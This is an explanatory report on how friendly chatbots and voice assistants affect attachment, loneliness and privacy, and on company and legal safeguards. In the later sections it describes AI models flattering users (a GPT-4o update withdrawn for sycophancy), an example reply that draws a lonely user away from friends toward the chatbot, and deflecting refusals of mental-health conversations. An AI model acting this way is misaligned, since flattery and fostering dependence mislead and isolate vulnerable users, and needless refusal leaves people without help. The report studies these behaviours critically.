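Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how a chatbot's friendliness affects people over time (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They used a text model, but companies can make voice chatbots friendlier too. In the study, 2,028 British adults chatted with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people chatted with it once and answered questions a month later.

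The researchers used Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, and made five versions by adding a numerical adjustment to the model's internal activity as it generated replies. The warmest version's replies included jokes, claims of having feelings and experiences, and expressions of interest in the relationship. The coldest version's replies were formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, and varied whether the model had access to earlier conversations.

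In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Throughout the trial, people found warm and cold versions about equally helpful.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People who talked to warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and this difference grew over the month while they felt less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a habit that people want to continue even as they enjoy it less. That comparison may be a little strong. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sorry to lose harmless routines too.

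Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and also produced the most attachment. A company that tunes its assistant to please people could therefore make them more attached to it without intending to.

Confiding had a larger effect on reliance than warmth did. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to politics, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is good evidence that the emotional conversations caused the difference. But the reliance score included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, and political conversations give people little advice to act on. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that people relied on the AI too much.

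Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of daily use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health. Their result is more informative than the average changes in the OpenAI and MIT trial because they could compare daily users with people who had talked to the model only once.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, 2025), a smaller study that followed 149 people for five weeks, also found growing attachment. Eighty-nine participants were encouraged to use Copilot, Gemini, Pi or ChatGPT for social and emotional conversations, while the other 60 carried on as usual. In the encouraged group, attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points, and people became more comfortable asking AI for personal help. Whether these changes are good or bad depends on what the AI use replaced.

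### Trials that found a benefit or no effect

Some trials have found that chatbots help people, usually chatbots built for a specific purpose. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot that helped people question their beliefs about a breakup, a form of reappraisal, and reports a lasting reduction in distress. About 62% of chatbot users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of a control group that only completed a survey. A week later, the figures were 56% and 23%.

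The control group talked to nobody, so some of the benefit may have come from simply having a sympathetic conversation. The result still matters here because people could get help with a painful relationship without coming back every night.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students at several institutions used an app called Flourish for six weeks. They had to use it twice a week and averaged 3.5 days a week. They did better than a control group on positive feelings such as calm. The app seemed to help much less with negative feelings such as anxiety and anger, so it may be better suited to students who are coping than to those in distress.

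Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared a companion chatbot with word games over 21 days and found the chatbot no more habit-forming. This finding is mildly reassuring about short, scheduled use, but it is weak evidence about people who choose to talk to a companion app for hours.

### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

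Many surveys find that people who use chatbots for company are worse off than others. Chatbots could be taking up time that people would have spent with friends, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both could be true.

The best-known survey can't distinguish between these explanations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom also donated their chat histories. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. But just over half described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "romantic partner", and over 80% of the donated chat sessions centered on emotional and social support.

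People who used the app more intensively tended to report higher well-being overall. But *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found lower well-being among people who used the app for companionship, especially if they used it intensively. In that group, people who disclosed more also reported lower well-being. Intensive use was also associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks.

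Stanford HAI's article says that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. The survey doesn't show this, because it questioned people only once. People in serious trouble have more to disclose, so they may have felt worse before they opened up.

Following people over time can help show whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). At any one time, 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots socially, which could mean for regular conversation, company or advice about life decisions.

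Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that people who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. This supports the idea that isolation and chatbot use increase each other.

Only one of these links held up when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. They accounted for events such as breakups and moving house, but something they didn't measure, such as worsening depression,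 could have increased both isolation and chatbot use.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the Character.AI survey, surveyed 1,182 users of the app and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more at the second survey, whether for longer, for companionship or for disclosure, spent less time with other people in person. People who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

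The researchers take this as evidence that chatbots displace human company, but they measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. The same pattern would appear if people lost touch with friends for some other reason and then turned to Character.AI. After the researchers accounted for later chatbot use and earlier well-being, initial chatbot use had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, and the indirect links they found were very small.

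The study also lost many of the people most important to follow, because those who used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return for the second survey. Most of the missing people had left the recruitment website. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but they could not determine what happened to the people who didn't return.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start later disclosed more, but people who disclosed more at the start didn't use chatbots more intensively, or more for companionship, a year later. This suggests that confiding follows from heavy use more than it leads to it, at least on a companion app.

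Another way to test whether AI causes loneliness is to take it away. In their study of active ChatGPT users, discussed earlier, Zhao and colleagues report that people became less lonely and interacted with others more when they deactivated AI. This supports the view that AI use can displace human company. But most of these users relied on ChatGPT mainly for productivity and may have asked colleagues for help with tasks such as spreadsheets instead, so emotional conversations may have had little to do with the change.

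Loneliness probably leads people to use chatbots, which probably make some of them lonelier. But the trials so far don't suggest that using one for a few minutes a day makes the average adult much lonelier.

### Who is most at risk

Almost every account of who is vulnerable includes people with few confidants. They use chatbots for company more than others do, and on Character.AI, intensive use was associated with lower well-being mainly among people with small social networks. The evidence is fairly consistent, but nearly all of it is correlational. These people may also have the most to gain. An evening with an assistant may replace an evening with a close friend, but someone with no friend to call gives up less, unless the assistant also removes their reason to go out and meet somebody.

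Heavy users have worse outcomes in OpenAI's records, in its trial with MIT and in the Character.AI follow-up. This is the most consistent finding in the research, but heavy use could be a symptom of trouble as easily as a cause. Time spent is also a crude measure, since some intensive users in the Character.AI survey were doing well, particularly those who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who trusted ChatGPT more and felt more drawn to it also showed more dependence and problematic use. These attitudes may help identify people at risk better than time spent does.

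A long relationship with a chatbot also exposes people to a loss they can't prevent. According to Nguyen and colleagues, users of the companion app Soulmate described its shutdown as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes how reliance deepens gradually, in stages familiar from human relationships. The most attached users may therefore not have noticed when the chatbot went from an occasional comfort to something they would grieve for.

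The public worries most about teenagers, but the direct evidence about them is the weakest. The main studies described here recruited adults, though companion apps are popular with American teenagers. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report on young people in Britain, cites earlier research suggesting that companions may relieve loneliness, and other studies warning that they may create dependency and distort young people's ideas of a healthy relationship.

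The best-known case is that of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. In a lawsuit filed in October 2024, his mother alleged that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, which he experienced as a romantic partner, and had withdrawn from his life offline. A case like this can't show how common such harm is, but it can justify precautions before researchers know.

Teenagers are probably more vulnerable than adults, because they have had less practice at making up after a quarrel and don't get any from a chatbot, which they never have to apologize to. Results from adults could therefore understate the danger to teenagers. But they could also overstate it, because many teenagers see their friends at school every day whether or not they talk to a chatbot at night.

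## Who else can learn what was confided?

Suppose Helen tells the smart speaker in her kitchen that her husband, Tom, has started drinking again. She asks how to raise it with him and adds that she is thinking of leaving. Several people could find out, starting with anyone else in the house, even though she may feel that she has told nobody.

### Within earshot

Someone in the hall might hear the assistant's reply even if Helen whispered the question, and no company rule can prevent that. Ferland and colleagues suggest that assistants in shared homes let people lock their personal information with a passphrase, gesture or voiceprint. This could stop the assistant from repeating Helen's secret to Tom later, but he could still overhear it while she is talking to the assistant.

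The speaker may also record things Helen never meant it to pick up. By default, an Echo speaker sends sound to Amazon only after it detects its wake word, according to the October 30, 2026 version of Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. It can detect the wake word by mistake, for example when someone says the name "Alex". Amazon's servers then check the sound again and end the recording if they don't detect the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* in May 2026.

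The newer Alexa+ switches on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for another request. If Alexa has just answered Helen when Tom walks in and asks her what is wrong, Amazon could also receive her reply to him.

Google's assistant can also start by accident. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, says that a recording may begin a few seconds before activation. If Gemini responds to an accidental activation, Google treats the recording like any other request.

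Siri users sued Apple, alleging that accidental activations had recorded private conversations. Apple agreed to a $95 million settlement, so no court decided whether the claims were true. The company said it settled to avoid more litigation, according to MacRumors' *Apple Highlights Privacy Commitment After Settling Siri Spying Lawsuit* (2025).

### What the companies keep

How long Helen's complaint is kept depends on which assistant she used. The table shows the default rules from the two Amazon pages, Google's notice, Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* and OpenAI's *Voice Dictation*.

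| Assistant | How long the company keeps her words by default | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Recording and transcript until the account holder deletes them | October 30, 2026 |
| Gemini apps, including Gemini Live | Recording and transcript for 18 months | October 26, 2026 |
| Gemini for Home | Requests for 18 months | May 30, 2026 |
| Siri | No recording; transcript for up to two years, or longer if someone has reviewed it | February 11, 2026 |
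| ChatGPT's dictation | Recording for as long as the chat, then up to 30 days | Undated |

Apple said in a February notice that it stores Siri transcripts under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, not the user's name. But the notice came seven months before Siri AI, whose app keeps past conversations. OpenAI's rule covers dictation, where ChatGPT turns speech into a written message, but not spoken conversations with ChatGPT.

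Users can shorten most of these periods. An Alexa account holder can choose to save no recordings, though Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days. Some Echo owners could once avoid sending recordings to Amazon, but the company withdrew that option in 2025, according to a report by Scharon Harding quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*. If Google's "Keep activity" setting is off, Gemini saves new chats for 72 hours. OpenAI may keep ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

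When people dictate to Claude, Anthropic deletes the audio after transcribing it but keeps the text, according to Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation*. Deleting the recording of Helen's shaking voice therefore protects her more than it protects Tom, because the text still includes what she said about his drinking.

Companies may also have used a conversation to train their systems before the user deletes it. Amazon can keep systems it trained on data that was later deleted. OpenAI uses individual users' chats to improve its models unless they opt out (OpenAI, *How is data retained in the macOS app*). Studies cited in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) found that many users didn't know this or didn't understand how to opt out.

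Regulators and courts can make a company keep less data or more. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Privacy Notice* (2026) reports that Amazon settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, for $25 million in 2023 over unlawfully keeping and using children's voice data. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, according to a post in the forum thread *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?* The order came in a copyright case that didn't involve most of those users, and it stopped applying to new chats that September.

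### When the account belongs to Tom

Many couples share one speaker, and whoever set it up usually controls the account. If Tom set it up, he may be able to use the account to find out what was confided, even if he didn't overhear it.

Amazon lets account holders play back recordings and read transcripts, along with Alexa's replies. It saves requests to the account linked to the device, so Tom could presumably listen to Helen's complaint and the advice she got. If she had asked Alexa+ to remember something, anyone using the device might be able to retrieve it.

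Google's guidance on guests, in its August 24, 2026 version, is more explicit about this. When a speaker doesn't recognise someone's voice, Google may save that person's requests in the owner's account. The owner can read them but not hear the recordings. Helen can avoid this by linking her own account to her voice, or by turning on Guest Mode, which automatically deletes requests from the owner's account. Anyone in the house can turn Guest Mode off by asking.

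Tom could also listen live through Drop In, a feature that opens an audio connection to another Echo without anyone there having to answer. People can switch the feature off. When it is used, the speaker plays a tone and shows a light, which help someone who is in the room and knows what they mean.

This could be dangerous for someone with a controlling partner, though in most marriages the worst result would be a painful conversation. In 2018, The New York Times reported that abusers were using connected speakers, cameras, locks and thermostats to watch and harass their partners. The person who had installed the devices often controlled them and understood them better than their partner did. A woman in this position may be safer asking for help on a device and account that her partner can't access.

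### Reviewers and advertisers

Human reviewers may read or hear a small share of conversations. Amazon has reviewers check what it calls "an extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions to see whether Alexa interpreted the request correctly and answered well. Google disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals, and advises people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

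Apple has staff or contractors review some Siri transcripts by default. It reviews recordings only if users opt in, and only its own employees may listen, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026. Apple introduced the opt-in after The Guardian reported in 2019 that contractors who graded Siri's performance regularly heard medical details and couples having sex. It also halted the grading program and promised to stop keeping recordings by default, according to AppleWorld.Today's *Apple issues statement about Siri's privacy protections*.

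A reviewer is unlikely to come across Helen's complaint. If one does, removing her name may not make it anonymous, because she may have named Tom and mentioned where he works.

Advertisers are unlikely to receive a recording, but a company can use what Helen says to choose the ads she sees. The rules vary even among Google's products. In October 2026, Google said it was not using chats in the Gemini apps to show people ads, and promised to tell them if this changed. Its list of Gemini apps doesn't include home speakers. In the June 13, 2026 version of its home privacy commitments, Google said it might use the text of requests to the older Google Assistant, but not the recordings, to personalise ads.

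Amazon shows some ads on Alexa based on people's interests, though people can opt out. Amazon gives the example of someone who orders paper towels and may then see ads for cleaning products. That is harmless, but an ad for help with a partner's drinking, shown on a shared kitchen screen, could reveal a good deal to others in the household. In its *Alexa Terms of Use*, Amazon tells people not to share sensitive personal data with Alexa if they don't want the company to use it.

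Apple says it never sells Siri transcripts or uses them to build a marketing profile. Some people who sued over Siri said they had seen ads for things they had only talked about, but MacRumors reported that there had never been any indication that Apple shared the recordings. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said it would match ads to the subject of a conversation, keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, and not share the chats with advertisers. It isn't clear whether a complaint about a husband would count as sensitive.

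### Why a chat isn't privileged

If Helen and Tom divorced, Tom's lawyer might be able to get Helen's saved conversations with the assistant from Helen herself, without going to Amazon. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant records that the other holds. A court can limit these demands, but it will not protect the conversations as it would a session with a therapist.

American law protects some confidential conversations because people might otherwise not seek help they need. This protection, called privilege, has long covered conversations with lawyers, and the Supreme Court recognised it for psychotherapy in federal courts in 1996. In both cases, it depends on a confidential relationship with a professional, who has duties to the client. A general-purpose assistant has no licence and owes no professional duties, even if its replies resemble a therapist's. *Measuring Personal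 Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that users may wrongly assume conversations with an assistant have the same protection as therapy.

A federal judge in New York applied this reasoning to a chatbot in February 2026, in United States v. Heppner. The defendant had used Claude to work on his defence and argued that the exchanges were privileged. The judge rejected this, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to the authorities, so the defendant could not expect confidentiality. The same month, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff who was representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. But that court relied on a separate rule that protects preparation for a lawsuit, which wouldn't cover Helen's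 complaint in the kitchen.

Police can seek user information from the company that runs the assistant. According to TechPlugged's *What personal data does the Amazon Echo Dot Max send*, Amazon says it gives police this information only in response to a valid and binding order, such as a search warrant, and usually tells the user unless the law forbids it. Seymour and colleagues note that after police tried to use Alexa recordings in a murder trial, legal scholars began to look more closely at how poorly the law protects data recorded at home and stored elsewhere.

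### When someone makes a threat

A company may sometimes contact the police without an order. American law allows, but doesn't oblige, communications providers to disclose what a user wrote or said if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. Google lists protecting the public from harm, "as required or permitted by law", among its reasons for processing Gemini chats.

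OpenAI said in August 2025 that when someone seems to be planning to harm others, its systems send the conversation to a small team of reviewers. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, the company may tell the police. It said at the time that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy.

It is hard to judge when a company should report a conversation to the police. If Helen says "I could kill him", she is almost certainly just angry, and a police visit could frighten her and reveal to Tom what she said. But in February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months after OpenAI had banned the attacker's account. OpenAI had considered alerting the police but decided that the conversations didn't show an imminent threat. It has since said that it made its criteria for contacting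 the police more flexible.

Therapists face a similar problem, since many American states require or allow them to break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone. But a reviewer has only the conversation to go on, whereas a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask what she meant.

### How much people can work out from a little

Helen mentioned only Tom's drinking and her thoughts of leaving, but a listener could guess much more. In the Minnesota study of Joanna, strangers drew as many as 20 or 30 different inferences from some single remarks. When they read the remark about eating a bigger snack out of anger over a test, they inferred that the person was in school and had trouble controlling their eating and emotions.

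The 20 inferences came from many people reading the same words, since each reader could enter only three per remark. Some guesses were fanciful, such as one reader's idea that a person making sweet rolls might play the video game Skyrim, but the researchers judged most of the inferences reasonable. A false inference can also do harm if an employer or a court believes it.

People seem to underestimate what their requests reveal in combination. When earlier studies asked voice assistant users about single recordings, most users didn't consider them sensitive. For *What is Sensitive About (Sensitive) Data?*, Gómez Ortega, Bourgeois and Kortuem (2023) collected 8,735 recorded requests from 22 users of the command-based Google Assistant and interviewed 17 of them about their own data. The researchers showed them single requests, then patterns across many requests, and then what someone could infer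 from those patterns.

Most participants reached what the researchers call a tipping point, after which they saw their recordings as more sensitive and intimate. One request for a 6 a.m. alarm reveals very little, but months of alarms, weather checks and music can show where someone lives, when they get up and when their routine changes. The interviews encouraged people to think about privacy, so they don't show that users worry about this in everyday life. They do suggest that people who call their recordings harmless may not have considered them together.

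A language model can make such inferences far more cheaply than a person can. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how much a model could infer from one typed conversation about mental health. To avoid exposing real people, they took 240 profiles from a national American health survey and had a Claude model play each person in a chat with a simulated chatbot, with instructions to be brief and treat personal information as private. They then gave another model only the conversation and had it guess 21 facts from the profile, such as the person's age, occupation and severity of depression.

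It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive. Longer conversations and more distressed users did not account for most of the exposure.

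Some of these figures sound worse than they are. A chat about mental health will nearly always reveal something about the person's mental health, and for a fact such as sex, three guesses will almost always include the right answer. The people were also simulated by a model that was given their profiles, and it may have revealed more clues than a real person would, or different ones. Overall, though, the conversations contained about as much disclosure as real counselling transcripts. The study still gives good reason to think that withholding a few details won't keep them secret. It doesn't show how much more or less a model could infer from speech.

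### Tom never agreed to this

When Helen chose to talk to the assistant, she gave a company information about Tom's health and marriage without his having made that choice. He might not have told his own doctor the same things. The donated ChatGPT histories showed that sharing other people's information in this way is common.

People have always complained about their partners to friends without asking permission, and forbidding it would be cruel. Gómez Ortega and colleagues describe contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that helps explain why confiding in an assistant might be different. Under this theory, whether it is acceptable to share information depends on who it is about, who passes it on, what it concerns, who receives it and on what terms. Tom might accept that Helen talks to her closest friend about him, because he knows the friend and expects her to be discreet. He might still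 object to a company storing the same words for 18 months and training a model on them.

The companies' rules give Tom little protection. Google asks people to get permission before they record others in a Gemini Live conversation, but this rule covers Tom's voice, not what Helen says about him. Under some privacy laws, including the European Union's, he may have the right to object to Google's use of his personal data or to ask it to correct false statements in Gemini's replies, but he would have to know about the conversation to use these rights.

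If Tom controlled the account, he could find out what the company holds about him by reading a complaint that Helen had good reason to keep from him. The settings that keep the complaint private also keep him from finding out. Protecting her privacy is probably the right priority, especially if she is afraid of him, but it leaves Tom depending on her discretion.

Helen can protect her husband a little by leaving out his name and employer, which she seldom needs to mention to get advice. But if she uses Siri, "my husband" may already identify him, because her phone can send Apple the names and relationships in her contacts to help Siri understand her.

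## What have companies and lawmakers done, and does it work?

Companies have mostly tried to change what their models say to people who confide in them, while lawmakers have focused on notices, breaks and referrals to crisis services. There is fair evidence that companies can make a model's replies less flattering and better suited to someone in distress, but much less evidence that users end up better off. Most of these measures were designed for typed chat or companion apps, and some work poorly on a smart speaker.

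### Training models to disagree

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

Anthropic has tried to reduce sycophancy by adding examples of relationship guidance to the training of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The rate of sycophancy halved in Opus 4.7 after this training, and Anthropic reports that the model improved on other subjects too. The wider improvement matters because relationships weren't the subject with the highest rate. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding of sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality.

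Opus 4.7 probably differs from its predecessor in other ways too, so this set of examples may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic also measured typed replies rather than what happened in users' quarrels. In the *Science* experiments, people who talked to a disapproving model were more willing to make up than those whose model endorsed them, which gives some reason to hope that less flattery helps. But halving how often a model flatters is a much smaller change than instructing it to disapprove.

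Companies also have a reason to keep their models somewhat agreeable, since people in those experiments preferred the model that took their side. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI (2026) promises to optimize for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders can't check this without seeing what the company rewards in training.

Changing a model can hurt people who have grown attached to it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when a company updated the companion's personality. That is a good reason to warn users and make changes gradually, but not to keep a model that tells both sisters in a quarrel they are right.

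### Rules about friends, break-ups and angry emails

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) instructed models to support people's ties to the wider world, even when someone treats the model as a companion. It barred models from taking part in a relationship that weakened a person's ability or desire to have human ones. OpenAI gave this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses building on its models could switch it off.

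In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to stop talking to all their friends because "they never understand me anyway". In the approved reply, the model sympathizes, warns that this could leave them lonelier and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. In the rejected reply, it agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me". In another example, a user feels lonely one evening, and the model may offer to talk but may not say that it wishes it could hold them.

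A third user asks whether to break up with a man she isn't sure she likes any more. OpenAI rejected the reply "Honestly? Yes" and approved one that left the decision to her and asked when her feelings had started to change. Despite this rule, the OpenAI team that reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice found that it gave definite answers to questions that don't have them.

The same document told models not to pretend to know what a distressed user is going through. Helen's assistant came close to pretending this when it said it would feel torn too.

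OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 29, 2026, version is organized around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. One passage, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, deals with someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the person think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made.

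If Helen dictates a furious answer to Ruth, the assistant can ask whether she wants to wait until morning, but the choice is hers. She can also ask it to argue her side. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), though, the assistant shouldn't assume she wants a one-sided answer just because she might like to hear one.

Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. Quarrels produce many hard cases. For example, Helen might insist on the furious answer after two warnings, or Ruth might really have behaved badly.

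Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), relies less on rules. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can support someone who leans on it emotionally, while also showing concern for their having other good sources of support. By this test, Helen's evening talks about Ruth are fine if she would be glad of the habit when thinking clearly. But a model has to judge this from what Helen tells it, and someone who uses it compulsively may sincerely endorse the habit.

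According to The Decoder, Anthropic also distrusts fixed rules such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". It worries that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person could learn to put protecting itself first.

Neither approach guarantees that models comply. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own published guidance, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It used the developers' own models as judges. This is a minimum standard, since a model should at least follow its developer's guidance as judged by that developer's models. The test predates both 2026 documents and covers much more than emotional conversations. But OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

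### Sending people to someone else

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, to better recognize distress and guide people toward offline support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards.

According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice emotional overreliance, where someone treats it as their main source of emotional support, and to encourage them to contact real people. The company said it will expect the same of future models.

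This is the strongest result any company has reported for a safeguard of this kind, but it measures only whether replies meet the experts' standards, not whether they lead anyone to call a friend. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign similar users to receive the old or new replies, then ask them a few weeks later whom they had talked to.

The usual objection to referrals is that they leave people with nobody to ask. Someone who can't afford a professional may feel turned away by a suggestion to see one, as the woman using a companion app in Nguyen and colleagues' study seems to have felt.

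In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI said that a model should never change the subject or quit a conversation about mental health. It rejected "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" as a reply to someone considering suicide, along with a reply that opened with "I am not a therapist" and moved straight to a helpline. The approved reply expressed sympathy first, then suggested talking to someone the person trusts and gave helpline numbers.

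The better answer to the objection is for assistants to refer people to help and keep talking to them. An assistant might ask Helen who else knows how frightened she is about her mother, which costs nothing and needs no appointment. Models may not manage to do both late in a long conversation.

### Breaks, reminders and age limits

ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions, which OpenAI says is meant to keep time with it "intentional and balanced". Session length is easy to measure, but it may be the wrong thing to measure. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to a warm chatbot over a month of talking to it for only 5 to 10 minutes each weekday, so a reminder after one hour or three would not have reached any of them.

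Reminders that the listener is an AI are of limited use because most people already know, and knowing didn't make advice any less persuasive in the *Science* experiments. Children and people losing touch with reality might still need them.

The reminders could do harm. A man who talks to an assistant because he has nobody else may not want to be told, just after describing his wife's death, that he is talking to a machine. The experiments on labels give this worry some support, since people generally felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. But those people had often believed, or could have believed, that a human wrote the reply, whereas this man already knows he is talking to an assistant. Designers could also avoid interrupting a confession by putting the notice at the start of the conversation. The experiments tested labels on single replies or short exchanges, so they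 don't show how repeated notices affect a lonely person over six months.

Companies have done the most to protect minors. Anthropic doesn't allow people under 18 to use Claude, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for them in November 2025. OpenAI still allows teenagers but has added parental controls, set separate principles for how its models should treat them, and taken advice from an expert council on well-being.

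Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and concluded in October 2026 that it was an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The test judged the product as a whole, so it doesn't show that parental controls or any other single measure is useless.

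Age limits are hard to apply on a shared speaker because the account usually belongs to a parent, but the person using the speaker may be a child.

### What developers say about the voice itself

In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI warned that a human-sounding voice could lead people to trust the model too much and rely on it emotionally. The report mentioned a tester who told the model, "This is our last day together." In a later post, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI staff expected people to form "real emotional connections with ChatGPT" and promised more tests of the model's emotional effects.

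The company's published rule on voices does little about this. The 2025 Model Spec restricted a model to the preset voice the user or developer had chosen, but let it vary its tone and pace as a human speaker could. An assistant can therefore still sound tender, even though the rule stops it from imitating Helen's sister.

There isn't yet a strong case for making voice assistants sound colder. The revised analysis of the OpenAI and MIT trial found no significant effect of voice on loneliness or dependence. Changing what assistants say looks like a better approach for now, although the four-week trial may have been too short for voice to have an effect.

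Amazon, Apple and Google don't seem to have published anything as detailed about how Alexa, Siri or Gemini should respond to someone who confides in them. Amazon advises people not to share sensitive data with Alexa, but that advice is about privacy and does little to help someone who is already upset. Outsiders can hardly test whether an assistant follows its maker's guidance without knowing what that guidance is.

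### California and New York

The two best-known American laws on companion chatbots share a purpose but differ in whom they cover and what adults will notice.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026; annual reports from July 1, 2027 | November 5, 2025 |
| What it covers | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship |
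| Notice that the user is talking to AI | When a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | At the start, though no more than daily, and every three hours |
| Break reminder | Every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | Reasonable efforts to detect it, and referral to crisis services |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

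California's companion chatbot law exempts some smart speakers. An earlier text, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, excluded only customer service bots. The final text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also excludes a "stand-alone consumer electronic device" that works as a speaker and voice-activated assistant, but only if the device doesn't keep up a relationship with the user across conversations and doesn't produce replies "likely to elicit emotional responses".

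An old command-based Echo that sets timers easily meets these conditions, but a speaker running a language model may not. If it asks Helen two days later whether she ever answered Ruth, it is arguably sustaining a relationship, and if it comforts her, it is quite likely to draw an emotional response. Either would lose it the exemption, on the most natural reading of the clause. The exemption doesn't cover Siri or Gemini Live on a phone, or ChatGPT's voice mode, because none of them is a stand-alone speaker.

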